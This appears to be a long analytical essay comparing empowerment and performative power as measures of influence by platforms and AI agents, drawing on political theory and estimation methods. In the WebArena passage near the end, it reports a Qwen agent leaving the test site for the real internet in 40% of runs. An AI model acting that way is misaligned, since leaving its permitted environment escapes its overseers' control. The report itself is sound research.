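With two competing firms, performative power can be zero even when the service is very valuable to people. The proof also assumes that there is a single feature, that each firm accepts everyone whose feature is above a threshold, and that people go to whichever firm leaves them better off. A firm gains by accepting someone with a positive label and loses the same amount by accepting someone with a negative one, and the chance of a positive label rises steadily with the feature. The firms use the same threshold and are in a Nash equilibrium, so neither can gain by changing its threshold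 alone.

If one firm then raises its threshold, all its users leave for the other firm, which still uses the old threshold, so nobody's features change. If it lowers its threshold instead, it attracts everybody, but so many of the newcomers have negative labels that the firm makes a loss. Hardt and colleagues exclude loss-making predictors from the action set. The remaining actions move nobody, so P = 0. They compare this with Bertrand competition, in which two sellers of identical goods undercut each other until neither makes a profit.

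The result depends heavily on excluding loss-making predictors. If 10 minutes were the equilibrium threshold in the video example, a firm willing to lose money could lower it to 7 and displace creators by 0.45 minutes on average, as much as the monopolist could with a single minimum. To exclude such predictors, an investigator has to know what the firm earns from each user, which is the kind of information the general definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

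Users' immediate switching between firms also matters. In another model in the same paper, people spread themselves evenly and at random over C firms, whatever predictors the firms use. Each firm then has at most 1/C of a monopolist's power, so two firms would have up to half each. If the firms act together, for instance because the same investors own them, they jointly have a monopolist's power.

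The strategic classification results show that performative power, as defined, changes in a sensible direction with competition, at least when people are perfectly rational, but they are not evidence about any real platform. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that the rational people in such models respond to a rule in sudden jumps, which often doesn't match how real populations behave.

### When outcomes are partly chance

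Creators in the example respond to a given rule in only one way. Real behaviour is less regular, which causes a problem for the definition. Suppose each person decides whether to click by tossing a fair coin under the current predictor, and a second, independent fair coin under a new one. The two outcomes differ half the time, so if the distance between clicking and not clicking is 1, the average displacement is 0.5. But the new predictor doesn't change anyone's chance of clicking, so the channel from the choice of predictor to the click has a capacity of zero.

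In the search engine example from the background section, average displacement can be lower for a swap that removes almost half of result A's clicks than for a change that leaves A's click rate unchanged. Searchers click A 43% of the time when it is on top. Suppose clicks under the original and alternative pages are independent. An alternative page that kept the rate at 43% would have an average displacement of 2 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.49, while the real swap, which reduces the rate to 24%, would have one of 0.43 × 0.76 + 0.57 × 0.24 = 0.46.

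The formula compares two outcomes for the same person without specifying how the randomness in one relates to the randomness in the other. Nobody observes both outcomes, so no amount of data can determine that relationship.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this when they turn to measurement later in their paper, by defining z(u) as the list of probabilities with which a person would choose each item, rather than the choice itself. Someone who decides whether to click by tossing a fair coin has a click probability of 0.5 under both predictors, so their displacement is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a shorter version in which z(u) is the probability that u clicks the first item. Under this definition, the swap would score 0.19 if every searcher had the same click probabilities.

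The longer version gives at least 0.38 for the same swap, because it adds up the absolute changes in probability over all items, and any probability A loses must go to another item or to clicking nothing. Two studies can therefore differ by a factor of two only because one used the full list.

Probabilities are harder to measure than single outcomes, because a person's probability of clicking can't be estimated from a single click. Using them also requires deciding what counts as chance. Someone who always clicks A in the morning and never in the evening has a probability of 0.5 over the day, but at any given hour it is either 0 or 1. If z(u) includes every detail of the moment, all the probabilities may become 0 or 1, and the calculation again compares single outcomes.

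If the outcome is still the click itself, we have to make an assumption about luck instead. The earlier range of 19 to 67 changed searches in 100 assumed that luck plays no part. We could also assume that each person has the same luck under both orders. In that case, each searcher has a random number between 0 and 1 that stays the same when the order changes, and they click A whenever the number is below their click probability. If each searcher also has the same click probability as everyone else under each order, only 19 searches in 100 change.

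Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the click itself in their study of Google, so the problem can return there. Their lower bound still holds, because average displacement is at least the difference between the two click rates, 0.19, however the randomness in the two outcomes is related.

A more radical solution would be to ignore individuals and compare only the distributions of behaviour before and after. The natural measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Independent coin tosses would add nothing to it, and Hardt and colleagues show that it is never greater than the average displacement. But it doesn't capture people trading places. If a new ranking moved Ana from two hours to four and Ben from four to two, each would have moved by two hours, but the distribution would be the same.

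### Is the measure too flexible?

Someone could object that the investigator has so many choices that performative power can be almost any number they like. If F includes showing a blank page, a search engine's power over clicks on A is at least 0.43, since nobody could click A. If F contains only changes of font, it may be close to zero. The investigator also chooses the distance and its units, and changing from hours to minutes turns 1.5 into 90.

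Mendler-Dünner and colleagues intend this flexibility. They call performative power "a family of definitions that can be instantiated flexibly", which has a specific meaning only once someone has made the choices. An investigator can include many actions to find out what a platform could plausibly do, or only one to measure the effect of something it has already done. For the Google study, they chose six modest rearrangements that the company could easily implement, such as swapping two results or hiding the advertisements, so that their estimate would be a cautious lower bound on the effect of the conduct in the shopping case.

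The reply is convincing for a single investigation with a clear complaint, because the complaint largely determines the action and the outcome. If the complaint is that rivals lost traffic when Google moved them down, the action is that change in ranking and the outcome is the number of clicks those sites received. The reply is less convincing for comparing firms in different businesses. Hours of video and clicks on a search result have no common unit, and the definition gives no way to tell which sets of actions are equally broad. Hardt and colleagues leave open how best to make the choices in a given market, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner accept that the measure's legal relevance depends on them. In court, the two sides would probably argue about the action set much as they now argue about the boundaries of the market.

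## Potential and realised influence are distinguished within both approaches

Empowerment and performative power both measure potential influence, because both definitions take a maximum over possible actions. This is true of performative power even though researchers estimate it from the effects of actual or simulated changes, which can make it look like a measure of influence that a firm has used. Each measure has a counterpart for what the actor really does.

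| | In bits | As average displacement |
|---|---|---|
| What the actor could do | Empowerment | Performative power |
| What the actor does | Effective empowerment | Displacement caused by the action taken |

In either column, realised influence cannot exceed potential, provided that both entries describe the same situation. That condition is easy to break.

### What an agent's own behaviour produces

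Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define effective empowerment for agents built on language models. An agent in state s chooses an action a according to its policy π, its rule for acting, and then carries on under the same policy. The calculation looks at the state s* a random number of steps later, with nearby steps more likely than distant ones. Effective empowerment is

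𝔈_eff(π) = average over s of I(a; s* | s),

where the average covers the states the agent visits.

The formula for effective empowerment uses the agent's own way of choosing actions and takes no maximum. On the open grid, an agent looking one step ahead can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If it steps north half the time and east the other half, its effective empowerment is 1 bit. Its effective empowerment cannot exceed 2.32 bits, because empowerment is the largest value over all ways of choosing actions, including the agent's own.

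Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, use a slightly different version. The agent receives a label drawn at random from a fixed list, and its policy specifies how to act for each label. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and a later state. Potential empowerment is the largest value that any policy could achieve. With four labels, effective empowerment would be zero for a policy that ignored the label and could reach 2 bits for one that sent the agent somewhere different for each label. They warn that effective empowerment under an agent's current policy can be far below potential empowerment.

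The inequality fails if the two numbers come from different channels. For the search engine that had learned its users' tastes, the logs showed one bit of mutual information between the order and the click, although the capacity was zero, because the users' tastes determined both. Song and colleagues condition on the state s, which solves this problem if the state includes everything that affects both the action and what follows. Feedback can also break the inequality, since an agent that corrects its course after each gust of wind may have more control than open-loop empowerment allows for. And because effective empowerment is an average over the states visited, an agent that stays in the open can have higher effective empowerment than the empowerment of a corner.

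A gap between the two can reflect a lack of skill. Song and colleagues had language-model agents play two text games. In one, the agents moved around a grid with obstacles. In the other, Tower of Hanoi, they moved disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As the number of boxes on a four-by-four grid rose from 4 to 7, and the number of disks from 3 to 5, effective empowerment fell relative to the theoretical maximum, and the agents' average rewards also fell. The agents apparently failed to use options available in the harder games.

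A capable agent can also score low. An agent that always takes the best route to a single goal has an effective empowerment of zero, like the grid agent that always followed the same path away from the walls. This didn't happen in the games because the goals were random, so a capable agent had to vary its actions.

### What a firm's action has already done

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that performative power can apply to what a platform has done as well as to what it could do. If the action set contains only the past action, the maximum is taken over a single option, so performative power equals the average displacement that the action caused.

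Assessing a past change also requires a different baseline. The usual baseline is the predictor now in place, and comparing that predictor with itself always gives zero, so the investigator needs the predictor that the firm replaced. Because distance is symmetric, the investigator could instead keep the current baseline and ask how far people would move if the firm restored the old predictor. The two answers agree only if people's behaviour depends on the current predictor and not on earlier ones, and people who have got used to a new ranking may not return to their old habits.

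In the Google Shopping case, the Commission objected to what Google had done. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply performative power to the case to estimate what Google could do. Using partly assumed figures, they estimate that it could influence about 30% of the traffic to a rival's site. How much traffic rivals actually lost depends on how far Google moved them down in the search results, and for which searches.

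Performative power can even be smaller than the realised effect if the action set is too cautious. For example, a set that allows only swaps of neighbouring results leaves out a change that moves a rival down several places. If the firm's conduct is not in the action set, its effect may exceed the maximum over that set.

### An idle platform and a constant one

Suppose a video platform can order its feed by date or use a feed that promotes political videos. On any given day, 20% of viewers watch a political video whichever feed they see, 60% watch one only with the promoting feed, and 20% never do. Switching feeds therefore changes what 60 in every 100 viewers do. If the distance between watching and not watching is 1, performative power is 0.60. The channel from the choice of feed to whether one randomly chosen viewer watches has a capacity of 0.28 bits. Both figures are the same however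 the platform behaves, but the realised ones are not:

| What the platform does | Effective empowerment (bits) | Average displacement from the date-ordered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Always orders by date | 0 | 0 |
| Always promotes political videos | 0 | 0.60 |
| Tosses a coin each day | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The platform that always orders by date has potential influence but no realised influence on either measure. The platform that always promotes political videos also has zero effective empowerment, even though 60% of its viewers watch something they would otherwise have skipped. As with a search engine that always lists A first, the platform's choice never varies, so the outcome carries no information about the choice. Choosing between the two orderings by coin toss raises effective empowerment to its maximum but halves the displacement.

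Effective empowerment is therefore a poor measure of the influence of a platform with a fixed policy. An experimenter could supply the missing variation by giving a random half of viewers the date-ordered feed. The mutual information would then be 0.28 bits, but it would reflect the experimenter's choices rather than the platform's.

Displacement identifies the constant platform only because the calculation compares it with a feed it doesn't use. Someone has to choose that feed, and ordering by date isn't obviously neutral, since it favours whoever posts most often. In *Power*, the social theorist Lukes (2005) discusses a similar problem, which is when a failure to act counts as a use of power. He requires a baseline of expectations against which the missing action was feasible and others could hold the actor responsible for omitting it. For a platform, that suggests a comparison with a feed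 that it could have used and that its users had some reason to expect.

The idle platform may also have more influence than the table suggests. Lukes gives the example of writers under authoritarian regimes who censor themselves because they anticipate the regime's reaction, so the regime doesn't have to censor them. Video makers might similarly avoid subjects they think the platform could demote, even if it has never demoted anyone. Their caution is already part of the baseline, so neither measure would detect it. To detect it, an investigator would have to add an unusual action to the action set, such as the platform credibly giving up its ability to re-rank, and estimate what people would then make.

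### Which actions should count

Actions that the platform would never take can raise both maxima. Suppose we add the option of shutting down for the day, so that nobody watches anything. Empowerment rises from 0.28 to 0.62 bits, and the maximising distribution has the platform offline on 56% of days. Performative power stays at 0.60, because a shutdown affects only the 20% who would have watched with the date-ordered feed. If we also add the option of playing a political video automatically whenever anyone opens the app, and count that as watching, performative power rises to 0.80 and empowerment to 1 bit. Effective empowerment and the displacement caused by the platform's actual policy don't change.

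Hardt and colleagues choose different action sets for different purposes. Their result on personalisation allows every possible rule, and their result on competition leaves out predictors that lose money. For rankings, they limit how far the scores that determine the order can change. No score may change by more than the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores, which is enough to swap the top two results for every viewer at once. If one viewer has an unusually wide gap, a change of that size might also bring results from far down the list to the top for everybody else. To connect power with harm, they recommend an action set that reflects what the firm actually does.

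I don't think there is a neutral place to stop.

If every action technically open to a firm is counted, almost any service looks powerful, because the firm could shut it down. But every restriction on the actions counted assumes something about the firm. Leaving out unprofitable actions, for instance, assumes that the firm wants profit. If an investigator keeps only the action the firm would actually choose, the maximum becomes a forecast of the firm's behaviour, and performative power is reduced to the displacement caused by that single action.

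A sensible choice depends on why someone is asking. Lukes, building on a book by the philosopher Peter Morriss, separates the practical question of what others could do to us or for us from the moral question of who is responsible for an outcome. He notes that the practical question can extend to what people might do under pressure or when behaving irrationally. A regulator worried about a platform's next owner should likewise count actions that lose money, because that owner may not mind the losses. A court deciding whether to blame the platform needs to consider only what the platform did and what it could reasonably have done instead.

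Morriss also distinguishes "ableness", what an actor can do in present circumstances, from "ability", what it can do across a range of circumstances. Performative power, as Hardt and colleagues define it, is closer to ableness, because a platform's performative power may fall when a rival service opens, even if the platform itself has not changed.

### Ability and exercise in political theory

Political scientists had already argued about whether power is an ability or its exercise. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, started from the idea that A has power over B to the degree that A can make B act differently from how B would otherwise have acted. For an action w by A and a response x by B, he measured the amount of power as

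M = P(x | A does w) − P(x | A does not do w).

His example is a teacher who wants a student called Jones to read a certain book over the holidays. The chance that Jones reads it unprompted is 1 in 100. A polite request makes no difference, so its M is zero. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in 100, so its M is 0.98. For the search engine, the M of listing A on top is 0.43 − 0.24 = 0.19. This is an average treatment effect if the probabilities describe what happens when someone sets the action. M is zero exactly when the response is statistically independent of the action. With two actions, the channel capacity is zero under the same condition.

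Dahl doubted that a single scale could combine the size of a change with the number of people affected and the range of behaviour involved. He could get each of ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the students and drivers were comparable. Performative power combines the number of people with the size of the change by taking an average, but how it accounts for the range of behaviour depends on the choice of distance.

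Lukes accuses Dahl and other political scientists of the "exercise fallacy", the mistake of equating power with its use. In *Who Governs?*, his 1961 study of New Haven, Dahl counted how often each participant's proposals succeeded or failed and treated those with the largest share of successes as the most influential. This method would count somebody who could have won, but never needed to act, as having no power. Lukes admits making the same mistake in 1974, when he defined power by what happens when A exercises it. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agrees that the 1974 concept was flawed but argues that admitting this undermines Lukes's case. In his view, Lukes can save the argument only by accepting that it does not use a concept of power.

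The charge fits Dahl's count of victories better than it fits his formula. M is 0.98 for the teacher's threat whether or not the teacher makes it, so M describes an ability to affect Jones through one action. Performative power adds an average over people and a maximum over actions. Lukes points out that Dahl's article describes power in one place as what A can do and in another as a successful attempt.

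Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby defended studying victories by arguing that open conflict is the nearest thing to an experimental test of what people are capable of. Lukes accepts that exercising power can be evidence of having it, but objects that victories can mislead, because a group may be powerful enough to keep an issue from being decided at all. Similarly, a study of the changes a platform firm has made can show that the firm has at least that much power, but can't rule out that it has more.

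It is also tempting to measure resources instead of ability. Lukes and Morriss call this the "vehicle fallacy", and Lukes's example is the United States in Vietnam, where military superiority did not amount to power. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that it is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally. For example, the power of a sum of money depends on how much everyone else has. By that standard, a platform's market share could count as evidence of power if the investigator also considered how easily its users can leave.

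Some critics would rather drop the idea of ability, because explaining an outcome by someone's power to produce it can resemble the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". Lukes answers that people need to know what others could do in order to decide how to deal with them, even when that knowledge explains nothing that has happened. This seems right for performative power too. A regulator can use it to decide which platforms to monitor, but it can't explain why viewers watched what they did last year.

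Dahl's hardest problem was data. With James March and David Nasatir, he ranked 34 US senators by how much more often the Senate passed bills they had voted for than bills they had voted against. A senator who guessed how the majority would vote and joined it would rank near the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and the search engine that had learned its users' tastes raises the same problem. He ended the article with an imagined dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes giving up the general concept and speaking only of "Power 1", "Power 2" and so on, one for each method of measurement. The theorist answers that without the concept nobody could tell what was wrong with the measurements.

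## Estimating empowerment from a model or from data

Calculating empowerment requires the probability of every outcome after every action, including actions the agent never takes. On the grid, the rules of movement supply these probabilities, and a physics simulator can do the same for a robot. Without such a model, researchers have to estimate the probabilities from observations. An error in the estimates for a rarely taken action can greatly affect the calculated empowerment, because the action distribution that maximises mutual information may give that action a high probability.

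The rows also depend on how everything else in the world behaves. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute the empowerment of a person helped by a robot by averaging over the robot's responses, so the person's empowerment changes whenever the robot's policy does.

An agent that calculates its own empowerment has to use its own model of the world, which may be wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the result subjective empowerment, the control the agent believes it has, and calls the value calculated from the true probabilities objective empowerment. An outside investigator who uses an estimated table of those probabilities has the same problem as the agent, because the estimates may be wrong.

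### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Once the table is complete, the remaining task is to find the distribution of actions that gives the most mutual information. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972, which gradually moves probability towards actions whose outcomes stand out from the rest:

1. Give every action some probability, usually the same for each.
2. Calculate q(s), the overall probability of each outcome s under that distribution.
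3. For each action a, calculate how much its outcomes differ from the overall mix: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)], where the sum runs over the outcomes.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the mutual information, Σ p(a) d(a), stops rising.

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action 0 always leaves the state unchanged, and action 1 changes it half the time. If the agent uses them equally often, the state changes 25% of the time. The value of d is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits for action 0 and 0.208 bits for action 1. Their average, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information. Step 4 multiplies the two probabilities by 1.333 and 1.155. After rescaling, the probability of action 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.464.

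| | Share of action 1 | d(0) | d(1) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| After one update | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| After two updates | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Each update closes a little over a third of the remaining gap to 0.4. At 0.4, both actions have the same d, so further updates change nothing, and the agent's empowerment is 0.322 bits. The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest d, so the user can stop when those two values are close enough. After two updates, for example, the capacity must be between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. As Salge and colleagues point out, the starting distribution must not give any action a probability of zero, because multiplying zero could never raise it.

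In this example, the equal split is nearly as good as the optimum. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a case where it is much worse. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing each action equally often gives only 0.08 bits, but the agent's empowerment is one bit because it can choose freely between the two states. The paper also describes an agent with two actions and a trap it cannot leave. Over five steps, most of its 32 action sequences end in the trap, so choosing each sequence equally often gives 0.19 bits, while the capacity is still one bit.

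### Why long horizons are expensive

The number of rows grows exponentially with the horizon, because each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five and nearly 10 million of ten. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) contrasts this with value iteration, a common planning method that reuses the values of neighbouring states. Empowerment requires solving a separate optimisation problem for every state.

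Adding up one-step values instead would take little computation, but the sum can miss all of the agent's influence. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example that works like a lamp with two switches. The agent sets one switch and then the other, and the lamp lights only if the settings differ. If the agent sets each switch by coin toss, knowing only one setting doesn't help an observer predict the lamp, so the one-step values add up to zero. Knowing both settings determines whether the lamp is lit, which gives one bit of information.

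### Sampling, bins and noise

If the agent can experiment, the simplest approach is to try each action several times and count the outcomes. With few trials, this overestimates empowerment on average. In the two-action example, suppose the agent tries each action once. Half the time, action 1 changes the state and the estimate is one bit. Otherwise, both actions appear to do nothing and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, while the true value is 0.322. With two trials of each action, the average is still 0.41. Any estimated table of outcome probabilities whose rows are right on average has the same bias, because chance differences between rows look like control.

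Continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, make counting harder. An investigator can divide the range into bins, but if the bins are very narrow, nearly every observation has its own bin and every action seems to have its own outcome. Wide bins merge outcomes that the agent can tell apart. The position of the bin edges also affects the estimate. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2 appears to have more control at 1.5 than at 1.0 only because positions on either side of 1.5 are rounded differently.

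Jung and colleagues avoided bins by assuming that the outcomes of each action follow a bell curve. They estimated d(a) by Monte Carlo integration, averaging over random outcomes drawn from each curve. For a fixed distribution of actions, the sampling errors cancel out on average. But every draw must be compared with the curve of every action sequence, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Researchers therefore often leave out some sequences, which can lower the capacity but not raise it.

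Jung and colleagues also learned the curves from records of states, actions and next states. To predict several steps ahead, they used the average prediction for each step as the input to the next and ignored its uncertainty. This makes the curves too narrow, so they overlap less than they should and the empowerment estimate tends to be too high. Jung and colleagues considered the error negligible for the three to five steps they used.

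Continuous models need some noise, because without it an agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places of a single movement. If a simulator has no noise, the investigator has to add some, and the amount partly determines the empowerment estimate. *C-STEP* (2026) derives that, for a single sensed quantity with small noise, halving the noise adds one bit to the empowerment of every state. The ranking of the states stays the same, so a robot can still use the ranking to choose where to go, but the number of bits means little unless the noise describes a real sensor or motor.

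### Linear channels and water-filling

Sampling was too slow for controlling a robot in real time, so researchers looked for cases where empowerment could be calculated from a formula. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) replaced most of the sampling with calculations on Gaussian distributions and tested the method on a simulated pendulum. The more widely used approximation treats the effect of small actions as linear and the noise as Gaussian, as in the one-channel formula given earlier for agents that share a world.

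With several motors and sensors, a matrix describes how strongly each action affects each reading. A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, separates it into independent channels with gains g₁, g₂ and so on. If the noise in each channel has variance σ² and the agent puts power Pᵢ into channel i, then

𝔈 = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ²Pᵢ / σ²),

where the powers may not add up to more than the budget P.

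Water-filling finds the best division of power among the channels. It treats power as water poured into a tank whose floor has a different height, σ²/gᵢ², for each channel. The water fills the lowest part first, and its depth over each part is the power that channel receives. If σ² = 1 and the squared gains are 4 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A power budget of 0.75 all goes to the stronger channel and gives 1 bit. A budget of 2.75 raises the water to a height of 2, which puts 1.75 in the stronger channel and 1 in the weaker. The channels carry 1.5 and 0.5 bits, so empowerment is 2 bits. When several agents interfere with one another, Shah and colleagues repeat the procedure for each agent in turn until the divisions stop changing.

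The power budget can change which of two states has higher empowerment. Suppose one state has a single channel with a squared gain of 4, and another has two channels, each with a squared gain of 2. The first state scores higher with a budget of 1 (1.16 bits against 1), but the second scores higher with a budget of 3 (2 bits against 1.85). Salge and colleagues found such a reversal with a simulated pendulum, which swung upright when its power was low but in some settings stayed hanging down when its power was higher.

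The linear approximation underestimates empowerment when a larger movement would give the agent new options, such as by bringing it to a box it can push. It overestimates empowerment when a joint reaches its stop and further effort has no effect. Limiting average power allows occasional very large actions, which a real motor with a fixed maximum could not perform.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

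Newer methods avoid building the full table. Mutual information also equals the drop in uncertainty about the action once the outcome is known, so one can train a model to guess the action from the outcome. If the model gives the true action a probability of q(a|s, s′) after seeing the agent go from state s to state s′, and the policy chose that action with probability π(a|s), then

average of [log₂ q(a|s, s′) − log₂ π(a|s)] ≤ I(A; S′|s) ≤ 𝔈(s).

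Belikov shows that the left-hand inequality becomes an equality when the model's probabilities are exactly right. The right-hand one becomes an equality when the policy uses the maximising distribution. In the two-action example, suppose the agent takes each action equally often. If the state changes, the agent must have taken action 1. If the state is unchanged, the probability that it took action 1 is one third. A model that assigns the correct probabilities after a change, but one half to each action when nothing changes, gives a bound of 0.25 bits. This is below the mutual information of 0.311 bits and the empowerment of 0.322 bits.

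These variational bounds therefore give values at or below the true value, at least when the averages are exact. With limited data, a model that has memorised its training examples can give a value above the true one, so the model needs to be tested on new examples.

Contrastive methods instead show a model a state, an action and several possible futures, and train it to give the highest score to the one that actually followed. The better it does, the more information the state and action must carry about the future. This also gives a lower bound, but the number of candidates limits the estimate. With 8 candidates, it can't exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits, however much influence the agent has.

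The choice of wrong answers also matters. If they come from other places and times, the model can often recognise the true future from the starting state alone. For example, an agent locked in a cell will still be there a minute later, whatever it does. Belikov points out that the score then combines what the state reveals about the future with what the action adds, which is the only part that concerns influence.

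### An estimator for language-model agents

Song and colleagues deal with this by subtraction in EELMA, first released in September 2025. It estimates effective empowerment from transcripts of what language-model agents saw and did. Counting strings fails on such transcripts because it treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different states. EELMA instead converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that descriptions with the same meaning get similar numbers. It then trains two contrastive scores, one for how well a future observation fits the current observation and one for how well it fits the current observation and action together. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

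Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not cancel when the number of wrong answers is limited or training is imperfect. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

They first tested EELMA on two text games small enough for direct computation, a five-by-five grid with boxes and Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Across 800 recorded games, the estimates ranked states much as direct computation did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. An agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, and one that could push the boxes scored highest. When another language model reworded the observations, the typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. The directly computed values also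 came from counts of recorded moves, so they are a good but inexact reference.

The estimates also rose and fell with performance in the games. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. A theorem gives some reason to expect a link, though it assumes that goals are spread evenly over all states, which is true of few practical tasks. If every state is also reachable and the agent tends to choose actions in proportion to how well they serve its goal, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward.

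Results were mixed on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. On three of its four kinds of site, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward, though each comparison involved only four models, from 2024 and 2025. On the shopping site the two were unrelated, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices, not navigation. With all sites combined, the correlation was 0.39. The reward was also higher for faster completion. On the Reddit-like forum, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o 15 of 106, but GPT-4o was quicker and had nearly twice the estimated empowerment, 0.71 bits against 0.39.

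Some high scores came from behaviour that didn't help with the task. In 40% of its runs on the forum, a Qwen model left the test site for the real internet, where it visited many different pages and failed its tasks. In a customer-service test for a retailer, where models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands that produced a variety of error messages. Both results fit the measure's definition, since the agents did influence what they saw next, but the measure is a poor guide to competence when nearly everything an agent does is a mistake.

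EELMA can also score individual actions. Song and colleagues modified a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a hidden username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, against −0.094 for invalid ones, although the researchers had not labeled logging in as important for the estimator. The true value cannot be negative, so the −0.094 shows that the estimates can be off by about a tenth of a bit.

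### Estimating the maximum from logged data

In October 2026, Garg and colleagues published a method that uses only records of past behaviour to estimate the most that agents could do, whereas EELMA measures what agents actually do. The method uses the random labels from their definition of effective empowerment and searches for the policy whose labels lead to the most distinguishable futures. Because there are 50 labels, the result cannot exceed log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits.

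The central component is an occupancy model. For each label, it gives the probability that the agent will be in state s⁺ at a random later time, on average 99 steps ahead. These probabilities satisfy a recursion:

p(s⁺|s, a) = (1 − γ)·1[s⁺ = s] + γ · average over s′ of p(s⁺|s′),

where s′ is the next state, the bracket is 1 if s⁺ is the current state and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.99. The recursion needs only single steps from the records. The model can therefore combine a step from one recording with a step from another and predict the results of a route that nobody has taken from start to finish.

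A policy trains alongside the occupancy model. It learns to make the futures under different labels easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions because the model has little data on others. The estimate is the mutual information between label and future state after training. If the occupancy model were exact, this would be a lower bound on the maximum, because no policy can exceed the maximum. With a learned model, the estimate can be above or below the maximum.

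Garg and colleagues tested the method on OGBench, a collection of simulated control tasks with recorded data. In a maze, estimated empowerment was highest at corridor junctions and low in dead ends. It fell sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sent the agent to a random exit. In a task where a four-legged robot played football, the estimate was highest when the robot was near the ball and dropped as soon as the robot kicked it away.

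Nobody can calculate the true maximum in these environments, so the only check was whether the maps looked sensible. None of four adapted older methods gave a comparable map. One reached its ceiling almost everywhere, another was noisy but showed the broad pattern, a third failed, and the fourth gave practically unbounded values. Three of the four estimated the information in the recorded actions, which is a different quantity from the maximum, so the comparison is better evidence that alternatives are lacking than that the new method is accurate.

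Garg and colleagues also tested empowerment estimates indirectly, by giving a learning agent a bonus for passing through states with high estimated empowerment. In five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, the agent learned faster or performed better than the same agent without the bonus. In the other four, it did about as well. They had tuned the size of the bonus for each combination.

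In one set of recordings used by Garg and colleagues, the robot almost always dribbled the ball when it was near it. With a small penalty for departing from recorded behaviour, the empowerment map peaked at the ball. A penalty ten times larger wrongly produced a low point there, because the policy could not learn to do anything except dribble. Both maps came from the same recordings, and the researchers knew which to believe because they already knew that a robot next to a ball has many options.

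### What logs of human populations leave out

An investigator studying a human population often lacks such knowledge. Ten search results can appear in 3,628,800 orders, and a search engine will have used only a small fraction of them for any given search. For the engine that swaps results A and B, the two known rows give a capacity of 0.0295 bits. Suppose the engine could also show a third page that nobody has seen. If between 24% and 43% of searchers would click A on that page, the capacity stays the same. If all searchers would click A, it rises to 0.57 bits. The logs are compatible with both possibilities. Leaving out untried pages gives a lower bound on the engine's empowerment, provided that the known rows are correct.

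Platform logs may not be a reliable substitute for an experiment, because platforms choose what to show people for reasons that also affect how people respond. Salge and colleagues allow observed data to stand in for an experiment only if nothing influences both the action and the outcome, and the outcome does not influence the action. The search engine that had learned its users' tastes did not meet these conditions, and the estimate of its influence from its logs was too high. Estimates from logs can also be too low. Suppose half of a platform's viewers are interested in politics. They watch a political video 60% of the time without promotion and 90% with it. The others watch 30% of the time without promotion and 60% with it. If the platform promotes the videos only to the uninterested half, both groups watch 60% of the time, and promotion appears to have no effect. But viewing would be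 45% if the platform promoted the videos to no one and 75% if it promoted them to everyone, which gives a capacity of 0.069 bits.

Analysing the two groups separately removes the misleading comparison but leaves each group with a missing row, because the platform never promoted to interested viewers and always promoted to the others. The more consistently a platform acts on what it knows about people, the less evidence its logs contain about what would happen if it acted differently.

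The problem of hidden reasons does not arise with the simulated robots, because a robot's next position depends only on its recorded state and its movement, whatever goal it was pursuing. But a viewer's next click may depend on a mood or a conversation that the platform has partly inferred and the investigator cannot see.

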